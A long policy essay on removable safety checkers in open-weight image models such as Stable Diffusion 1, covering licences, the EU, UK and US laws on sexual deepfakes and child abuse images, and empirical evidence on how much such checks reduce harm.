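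NVIDIA (2025) then added an exception for users who put in a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The exception suits developers who prefer their own filter, as some of Replicate's customers do. A hospital might also argue that a filter suited to medical images is an appropriate replacement for one that keeps blocking X-rays. The licence doesn't define "substantially similar", so users who swap one filter for another can't be certain they are still licensed.

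The newer agreement, NVIDIA (2026), has no guardrail clause and grants an irrevocable licence, with an exception for the same kinds of lawsuits. NVIDIA doesn't explain the change in the text. People who downloaded an earlier model may still be bound by the old clause, because each model comes with its own licence. But a developer who uses a model released under the new agreement can disable its safeguards without losing the right to use it.

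### Why licences rarely reach home users

A model's developer can identify a company that runs an image service and test the service from outside to see whether it produces forbidden pictures. If the company has broken the licence, the developer can threaten to sue or stop selling it new models. Investors and large customers may also ask whether the company has the right to use the model.

These rules are hard to enforce against someone running ComfyUI at home. The developer can't see whether a filter is on, and the user's rights under NVIDIA's 2025 clause could end without either side noticing. Even if the developer found out, suing one hobbyist would cost far more than the developer could recover. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to show that the user agreed to a contract, which is difficult if the user got the file from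 someone else.

No developer appears to have publicly enforced a licence against anyone for removing an image filter. The nearest case was a dispute over a model's release rather than how people used it. In October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had released, and then withdrew the request.

Payment firms have had a much greater effect than licences. Under pressure from these firms, Civitai banned models of real people. Many of those models were derived from Stable Diffusion, whose licence already forbade harassment.

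### The European Union's ban

The EU has banned some of these tools. The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July, added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Nude pictures remain legal if they are cartoonish or don't show an identifiable person.

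The ban applies to providers, the companies or people who supply a system, in two cases. The first is when the system is intended to make the banned material, such as a nudification app. The second is when a general system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

The second case could apply to many image editors, since most of the ones that AI Forensics tested undressed a woman in a picture when asked. A company that offered one of them in Europe with no other safeguard would have trouble arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

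Older models that work from text alone are a harder case. Stable Diffusion 1 can draw nudity and some celebrities, but it was not trained on pictures of most private individuals. To imitate one of them, a user has to add a LoRA, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is a significant technical modification. Training a LoRA takes few pictures and little time, so the change may seem minor, but it does alter how the model behaves.

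The AI Act exempts some open-source systems from its rules, but not from its bans on certain practices. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted this when the European Commission published its earlier guidance on those bans.

A larger uncertainty is whether a file of weights is an "AI system". The AI Act treats a model as one component, which needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary from a Swedish digital-rights site, concludes that someone who modifies a model and supplies a finished system for making the banned material may be covered, but that distributing the weights isn't clearly covered. If distribution isn't covered, the ban would apply more easily to the developer of an app built on FLUX than to Black Forest Labs.

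Even some app developers could fall outside the AI Act's rules for providers. Under the Act, a provider places a system on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. That clearly includes a company with a free app, but a student who puts a demo on Hugging Face might argue that the demo isn't a commercial activity.

The ban also covers people who use a system to make the banned material, including by getting around its safeguards. It doesn't cover switching a check off for lawful work or producing a banned picture by accident. An artist who disables a checker to paint nudes from imagination therefore doesn't break this law.

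It is doubtful that the ban on use applies to private individuals, though Alexandersson writes that it does. The regulation bans use by "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 amendments did not change that definition. A court might decide that making sexual pictures of someone else isn't purely personal, especially if the maker shares them. Otherwise, national criminal law would apply to home users instead.

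National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Large companies face whichever limit is higher, but the AI Act applies the lower one to small companies, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

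### Whether a removable check counts as a reasonable safeguard

The regulation doesn't settle whether a provider can rely on a check that users can remove. Recital 12 comes closest, but it is part of the introductory text, which explains how to interpret the rules and doesn't create obligations.

The recital lists measures a provider could use. Some affect the model's weights, such as cleaning the training data, and others run beside the model, such as filters on prompts and outputs. The recital doesn't rank these measures, so it doesn't automatically rule out a removable filter.

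Any measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the banned material. A provider must also account for foreseeable ways around them that need no "significant technical modification". This counts heavily against a check like the one in Stable Diffusion 1. Early tutorials on removing it show that removal is foreseeable, and removal is hard to call a significant modification because it left the model itself unchanged.

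Retraining a model to restore something its developer had filtered out is more plausibly a significant modification. The wording therefore seems to favour safeguards in the weights, at least for models that people run themselves. But whoever retrains the model may become the provider of a new system, and anyone can then use the retrained model without modifying it.

Another part of the recital is more lenient towards open releases. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, "taking into account" how it released the system, "such as open-source releases". A hosted service can fix a filter for all its users at once. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better version and warn people about the old one, but may be unable to do more. The recital seems to allow for this limit, though that doesn't mean the original safeguard was adequate.

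The 2022 checker would probably fail this test even if nobody could remove it. It missed many sexual pictures that commercial classifiers caught, and it can't detect whether a picture shows a real person.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Providers who rely on a removable check cannot know how much legal risk they are taking until the Commission adopts a final version or a court rules on a case.

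Others wanted the law to address open models more directly. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Eight were in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Their recommendations included extending the EU's rules to the misuse of open-weight models. The recital shows that lawmakers had open releases in mind, but the articles don't mention them.

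### United Kingdom

British law applies much more clearly to people using these models at home. It has long been a crime to make or possess indecent images of children, including realistic computer-made ones. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. These offences apply whether the maker switched off a check, used a program that never had one, or got past an active filter.

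The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, went further by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes electronic information as well as programs, so it could cover a LoRA or a retrained checkpoint that someone keeps on their own computer, while the EU's ban does not clearly cover either.

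An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion without its checker doesn't seem to meet the definition, since nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. Prosecutors might argue that removing the checker adapts the model, but they would still have to show that the person removed it for that purpose. Someone who retrained a model on abuse images could not use this defence.

In January 2026, the government told Parliament that it would use the same bill to outlaw nudification tools. The offence it described was aimed at the people who create and supply them. The EU's ban expressly covers systems with inadequate safeguards, so it applies more obviously to a general image editor with a weak filter than this offence does.

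The government also used the bill to require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues list that rule as enacted by October 2026, so the bill has evidently become law. Ministers often decide when each part of a UK act takes effect, and it is unclear whether the offences concerning tools applied by December.

### United States

The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main federal law on intimate images, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made one. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

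The act doesn't require image models to have a safeguard or make it a crime to create a picture of an adult and keep it private. Its removal rule also doesn't fit model-sharing sites well. An actress could use the rule to demand the removal of an explicit sample image from a model's page, but not the removal of a LoRA that imitates her, because the LoRA isn't itself an intimate picture.

Other federal laws cover sexual images of children, though they may not apply to everything a person makes at home. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to produce obscene pictures of children. The following year, a judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the pictures proceed, and the government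 appealed against the dismissal. None of the charges concerned whether he had disabled the model's safety checker.

The table compares the laws by whom they mainly reach.

| Law | Model developer | App or service | Host | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Unclear if it supplies only weights | Yes, if made for the purpose or lacking adequate safeguards | Not as a host; other EU rules apply | Doubtful for private use |
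| UK offence on child abuse image tools | Only if the tool is made or adapted for the purpose | Same | May depend on what it knows | Yes, for possessing such a tool |
| UK plan on nudification tools | Only if it supplies such a tool | Yes | Unclear | Not the main target |
| UK offence on creating sexual deepfakes | No | Not the main target | No | Yes |
| UK 48-hour rule | No | If it hosts users' content | Yes | No |
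| US Take It Down Act | No | If it hosts users' content | Yes, for pictures | Only for publishing or threatening to publish |

### Who has faced enforcement

Regulators have mostly pursued services. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, caused an international outcry in early 2026 by producing thousands of nude images of people, including minors. Paul, Weiss lists formal investigations into AI-made sexual images by the European Commission, the Irish data protection regulator and two British regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. Because Grok runs on its operator's computers, the operator could change the filters for everyone, and an investigation could pressure it to do so.

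In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of another site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages, not for the images it made.

It is too early to expect a fine under the EU's new ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading. It sent them under a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, and its announcement didn't mention Hugging Face or Civitai. Starting with app stores makes sense because many people find these apps there, but ComfyUI users get their models elsewhere.

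In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times.

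## Whether a removable check can justify an open release

The law has yet to settle whether a check that users can remove is an adequate safeguard. A developer has to answer a broader question before publishing a model at all, and can't change the answer later, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The case for relying on a check runs like this:

1. The model can produce harmful pictures.
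2. The check blocks those pictures.
3. Enough of the relevant users keep the check on.
4. Releasing the model is therefore acceptable.

The word "relevant" matters. If 90% of users kept the check, but the other 10% included nearly everyone who wanted to make sexual pictures of real people, the check would prevent almost none of those pictures. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the benefits of openness outweigh the harm the check fails to prevent.

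No developer appears to have set out the whole argument. Stability AI came closest in August 2022, when it wrote of working towards "a safe and ethical release" and named the licence and the safety classifier as things it had included for that purpose. It said it hoped everyone would use the model "in an ethical, moral, and legal manner", but it didn't claim that users would leave the classifier on.

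Stability AI's policy page, *Stable Safety*, says that the company filters the training data of the models it develops alone and puts its most capable models under a licence that forbids unlawful or exploitative use. The company also filters prompts and pictures, but only in its own hosted apps and programming interfaces. The page mentions no check for models that people run themselves, so the company that released the best-known removable check no longer cites one as a reason to trust its open models.

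### Counting the pictures a check stops

The second and third premises combine into a simple formula:

$$\text{harm prevented} = N \times k \times r$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts that would produce a harmful picture, *k* is the share of them made with the check on, and *r* is the share of those that the check catches. The Stable Diffusion 1 checker caught 40% of the unsafe pictures in the contest data, which gives a rough value for *r*. Nobody has measured *k*, so the values in this table are invented.

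| | Deliberate attempts | Accidental explicit pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Number without a check | 100 | 100 |
| Share made with the check on (invented) | 10% | 60% |
| Share caught | 40% | 40% |
| Pictures stopped | 4 | 24 |

A better classifier would help much more with accidents than with deliberate attempts. A perfect classifier would stop 60 of the accidental pictures but only 10 of the 100 deliberate ones, because the other 90 never pass through it.

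A stricter check usually blocks more harmless pictures, which gives people a reason to turn it off. If raising the share caught from 40% to 60% made *k* for accidental pictures fall from 60% to 35%, the check would stop 21 of every 100 such pictures instead of 24.

Even the count of four deliberate pictures is generous, because someone who gets a black image can keep trying until a picture gets through. The count of accidental pictures doesn't have this problem, since people who didn't want a nude won't try again to get one.

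The totals also count all pictures as equally harmful. The check stops 28 of the 200 pictures in the table, or 14%. If each deliberate picture does 50 times as much harm as an accidental one (another invented number), the check prevents only about 4% of the harm.

### The objection that anyone can remove it

Kamachee and colleagues make the fullest case against relying on a check. Stable Diffusion 1 came with a licence, a user agreement, beta testing and the safety checker, and they argue that none of these was a substantial barrier to misuse. Stability AI could not enforce the terms on people who had the weights, there were no reports that the beta test had looked for sexual pictures of real people, and users could trivially disable the checker.

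Kamachee and colleagues contrast this with DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had introduced four months earlier and kept on its own servers. OpenAI filtered the training data, the prompts and the finished pictures, and suspended accounts for suspicious activity. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual pictures of particular people.

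The filters don't fully explain that, because DALL·E 2's users also couldn't retrain the model. Kamachee and colleagues say that early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, and that it spread to private individuals after the release of DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new face from three to five photographs. DreamBooth requires access to the weights, so a company that keeps them private prevents users from applying it, whether or not the company has a good filter.

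The paper by Kamachee and colleagues is mainly about video models. It concludes that developers who train a realistic model without effectively filtering out explicit material, add too few safeguards after training, and then publish the weights "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. Shipping a separate filter would not exempt a developer from this conclusion. Kamachee and colleagues consider such filters worth including, and cite NVIDIA's Cosmos as an example, but they call them "empirically weak safeguards".

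The 2022 checker was weak because it missed many sexual pictures and because anyone running the model could switch it off. A developer could fix the first fault by choosing a better classifier, but no classifier would fix the second.

In their wider work on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved problems in five areas: curating the training data, training a model to resist tampering, testing it against tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where copies go. They do not focus on removable filters.

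The safeguards they prefer are not permanent either. They report that when outsiders tested the best tamper-resistant training, it held up for only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. An attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars may defeat even a model that resists thousands of steps. Much of this evidence comes from language models, but it suggests that users' ability to remove a safeguard isn't a sufficient objection to it, since the same objection would rule out every safeguard on an open model.

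Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect barriers reduce harm, so they would presumably agree that a check that is on by default does too. The disagreement is about how much it reduces harm, since changing a setting is far easier than retraining a model. A developer can reasonably include a removable check as an extra precaution, but needs much better evidence to cite one as the reason a release is safe.

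### Accidents, teenagers and intent

Preventing accidental sexual images is the easiest benefit to defend. Roughly 1% of pictures from ordinary prompts are sexual, and people who don't want such pictures have no reason to remove the check except that it sometimes blocks harmless ones. Stability AI described its classifier's purpose similarly in 2022. This benefit is a good reason to include a check, but accidental sexual images were never the main objection to releasing a model.

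A small obstacle might also stop people who act on impulse. Kamachee and colleagues stress that many of those who make sexual deepfakes are minors. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims. Eleven boys helped make or share the pictures. In South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024, more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

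The pictures in the Spanish case came from nudification apps. The person who would have to remove a model's check is the app's developer, who has the skill and often a commercial motive to do it. Some of these teenagers might well have given up if they had seen a black image, but the check is gone by the time a teenager opens the app.

The argument about teenagers therefore supports obstacles they can't remove much better than it supports removable checks. If the popular image editors on Hugging Face had working checks, visitors would have no setting to change. App stores and search engines can also make the apps harder to find.

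Kamachee and colleagues mention another benefit of safeguards: laws can target people who deliberately get around them. Switching off a check could then be evidence of intent, but the evidence is weaker if many innocent people do the same. Suppose 1,000 people use a library that has the check on by default, and 20 of them plan to make abusive pictures. All 20 turn it off, and so do 30% of the others, either because of false positives or to make lawful adult content. Only about 6% of the 314 people who turn it off are planning abuse.

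Disabling the check would be stronger evidence when combined with other evidence, such as a collection of photographs of a classmate. It would also be stronger if few innocent people had a reason to disable the check, which is another argument for an accurate classifier. But an abuser who installs ComfyUI never has to disable anything, so a prosecutor would not have this evidence.

### What the piracy evidence shows

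Kamachee and colleagues draw their evidence for small obstacles from online piracy. They report that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, citing Michael Smith's *What the Online Piracy Data Tells Us about Copyright Policymaking* (2023), a memo for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In discussing these removals, Smith gives a figure of more than 14% for e-books but doesn't mention 11%. For films, he says only that removing links from the first page of results moved some people to paid versions.

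The e-book figure comes from *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective* (Reimers, 2016), which measured how sales changed when private companies began protecting particular titles against piracy. Most of the gain came from preventing casual copying, not professional piracy, which fits the idea that small obstacles mainly affect people who weren't trying very hard.

*Internet "piracy" and book sales* (Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz, 2025) reports a smaller effect from a field experiment. For a year, the researchers removed unauthorised copies of one group of books and left another group alone. This substantially reduced the illegal supply, but the effect on sales was small and not statistically significant.

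That result weakens the argument about image models less than it seems to. Most piracy research measures whether people who stop copying start buying, because publishers care about sales. For abusive pictures, it matters only whether people stop making them, and the experiment did make illegal copies scarcer. For the same reason, a 14% rise in book sales doesn't imply 14% fewer abusive pictures.

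Research on blocked websites is more informative about a single developer's check. In May 2012, British internet providers had to block The Pirate Bay, then a leading piracy site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, which Smith co-wrote, found little change in the use of legal services. People apparently went to other piracy sites, used copies of The Pirate Bay, or got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

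When providers blocked 19 major sites in late 2013, people who had used those sites increased their use of paid streaming by 12% on average, ranging from 3.5% among the lightest users to 23.6% among the heaviest. This shows that obstacles can change the behaviour of heavy users, as long as the alternatives are also hard to reach. It doesn't show that heavy users were easier to deter, because they had more to lose from the blocks.

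A check on one developer's model is like the block on The Pirate Bay alone, because people can easily find another model. The check is probably weaker, because each user controls it, whereas an internet provider controlled the block. People looking for pirated films also meet the obstacle again with every search, but turning off a check once removes it for every later picture.

The piracy evidence applies better to the sites that distribute models. Removing links is like removing a LoRA from Civitai or Hugging Face, and blocking 19 sites is like several hosts acting together. Kamachee and colleagues apply the evidence partly to these sites, where it is reasonably persuasive.

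### Blocks on pornography sites

A closer comparison comes from American state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked everyone in most of the states with these laws, while other large sites ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed a panel of about 550,000 internet users to see how they responded.

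Total time on adult sites fell by about 10%. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. The other 50 hours divided like this:

| What happened to the time on restricted sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Continued through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

These figures can roughly replace the invented keeping rate. People got around the restriction for 30 of the 50 hours, leaving 20, or 40%. Half of those 20 hours moved elsewhere. If deliberate users of an image model behaved the same way, 40 of 100 attempts would meet the check and it would catch 16. Half of the people it blocked would get the picture from another model, so the check would prevent eight pictures.

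Eight is probably too high. A VPN takes some effort to install and may cost money, while disabling a check is free, and many programs don't include a check at all. The comparison also concerns legal pornography, which people may give up more or less readily than other things. Still, this is the best available evidence about a restriction that adults can get around when they want explicit material, and it suggests the benefit is small.

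*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang et al., 2026) shows how easily a developer could overestimate that benefit. Three months after an age-verification law passed, searches for a large site that complied had fallen by about 51%, while searches for one that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPN services by 23.6%. Anyone who looked only at the first site would have thought the law had halved demand. A developer that counts explicit pictures only from its own model risks the same mistake.

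Neither dataset settles the question about teenagers. Brown and colleagues had only adults in their panel, though they think the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds gives some indication of how younger people would respond. The panel also misses private browsing.

### What determined offenders choose

People who make sexual images of children seem to choose open models deliberately. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for them because the systems run on the offender's own machine, accept any prompt, and have no meaningful moderation or detection.

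Its analysts also saw offenders on dark-web forums advising each other not to use models that run on a company's servers, and some forums ban members who try. The offenders say they fear surveillance and leaving records that could identify them. They are avoiding the operator as much as its filter, so they would probably stay away from a hosted service even if it blocked nothing. A check on their own computer doesn't report to anyone, and they can remove it in private.

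The foundation doesn't estimate what percentage of offenders use open models, and it acknowledges that much of this activity takes place on offline devices and encrypted networks that it can't see. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. It found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 the year before. These totals don't distinguish between open and closed models, but the forum rules are direct evidence of what committed offenders prefer, so the keeping rate in the formula must be close to zero for this group.

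Larger obstacles don't necessarily discourage committed users either. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later a leading site for sexual deepfakes closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other sites until the end of September, using activity in other kinds of pornography there to estimate what would have happened without these events. People posted and requested more sexual deepfakes on those sites, and in some cases new contributors appeared.

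This is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't prove that the total stayed the same. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured the surviving sites, so the rise there could have been smaller than what was lost when the other site closed. Activity on one of the three had begun to rise before either event. The law's removal rule for platforms also hadn't taken effect, and the researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking anything down. Active enforcement might have had a larger effect.

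### What a new release adds

A developer might argue that its release makes little difference because similar models are already available. On this argument, only the release's marginal harm matters, meaning the harm beyond what would have occurred without it.

Sexual deepfakes existed before Stable Diffusion. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces open face-swapping models back to 2017 and counts nearly 200 nudification programs that such models support. Many of these programs need only a photograph, so a filter on written prompts would have no text to check. The pictures they produce often look fake, but Ding and Suresh point out that even an obviously fake picture can damage the reputation and health of the person it shows.

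Kamachee and colleagues argue that the earlier tools took more skill, were less flexible or gave less realistic results. If so, Stable Diffusion 1 added a lot to the problem in 2022, even though it didn't create it. Later releases may have added more. Hawkins and colleagues found a drastic increase in deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai in August 2024, the month Flux came out and two years after Stable Diffusion's release. The timing suggests that a better model attracts new misuse. But Hawkins and colleagues attribute the overall rise mainly to the low cost of retraining, and they counted models, not the pictures people made with them.

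If a new model adds nothing to what people can already do, releasing it without a safety check adds no deliberate harm, so an argument from low marginal harm doesn't depend on having one. If the model adds a lot, people who want to abuse its new abilities have a strong reason to remove the check. A removable check could justify an open release only if the model attracts many casual users who would neither change a setting nor look for another model. Such users may exist, but nobody has shown that they account for much of the harm.

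Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument from existing models, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They think it provides a pretext for a race to the bottom, because every developer can use it once a few models are out. Early choices also last a long time. LAION introduced its image collection in March 2022 but didn't release a version cleaned of child abuse material until August 2024, and models trained on the original are still in common use.

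The piracy research supports both sides to some extent. Blocking one site achieved little, as a developer defending its release would expect. Blocking 19 sites did have an effect, so the failure of one safeguard doesn't show that safeguards across a whole industry would fail. But industry-wide safeguards would help only if they were hard to remove, because users could otherwise choose any model and switch off its check.

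### Keeping the benefits of an open release

Few of these critics want to end openness, because its benefits are so large. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and says they allow many more people to test systems for faults and make the market less concentrated. Kamachee and colleagues agree that openness spreads power and helps safety research, and say their findings don't show that open models are harmful overall.

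Because Stable Diffusion 1 was released openly, outsiders could work out from the code what its safety checker blocked, and other researchers could retrain the model to make chest X-rays. A closed service would have prevented a great deal of abuse but made both projects much harder.

An open release can offer these benefits without relying on the check as its main safeguard. A developer can filter the training data and suppress explicit content before publishing the weights, and researchers can still examine and retrain the model. The model may lose some quality, as Stable Diffusion 2 did with pictures of people, and artists who work with nudity lose more. A fair assessment of a release therefore has to compare it with both a better-protected open release and a closed one.

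Few developers publish enough information for that comparison. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models for measures against sexual deepfakes. Four reports mentioned curating the training data, usually in less than a paragraph. One mentioned safeguards added after training, and none mentioned releasing the model in stages. The researchers also wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply. The developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders have no way to tell.

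*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how open a release should be by assessing its risks and requiring evidence that it is safe. A staged release is one way to gather that evidence. Kamachee and colleagues describe one in which the developer first lets people use the model through its own servers, then lets them retrain it there, and then publishes only some of its layers. The developer can watch for misuse at each stage and add safeguards before publishing the rest. They acknowledge that this is harder for small companies and academics than for large firms.

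A staged release would also let a developer test the third premise. While the model was still only on the developer's servers, the developer could let adults turn the check off for lawful uses, record how many did, and see what they asked for. No developer appears to have published such a count. It would reflect ordinary users' behaviour better than any estimate available now, though it would leave out the offenders who avoid hosted services because someone might be watching.
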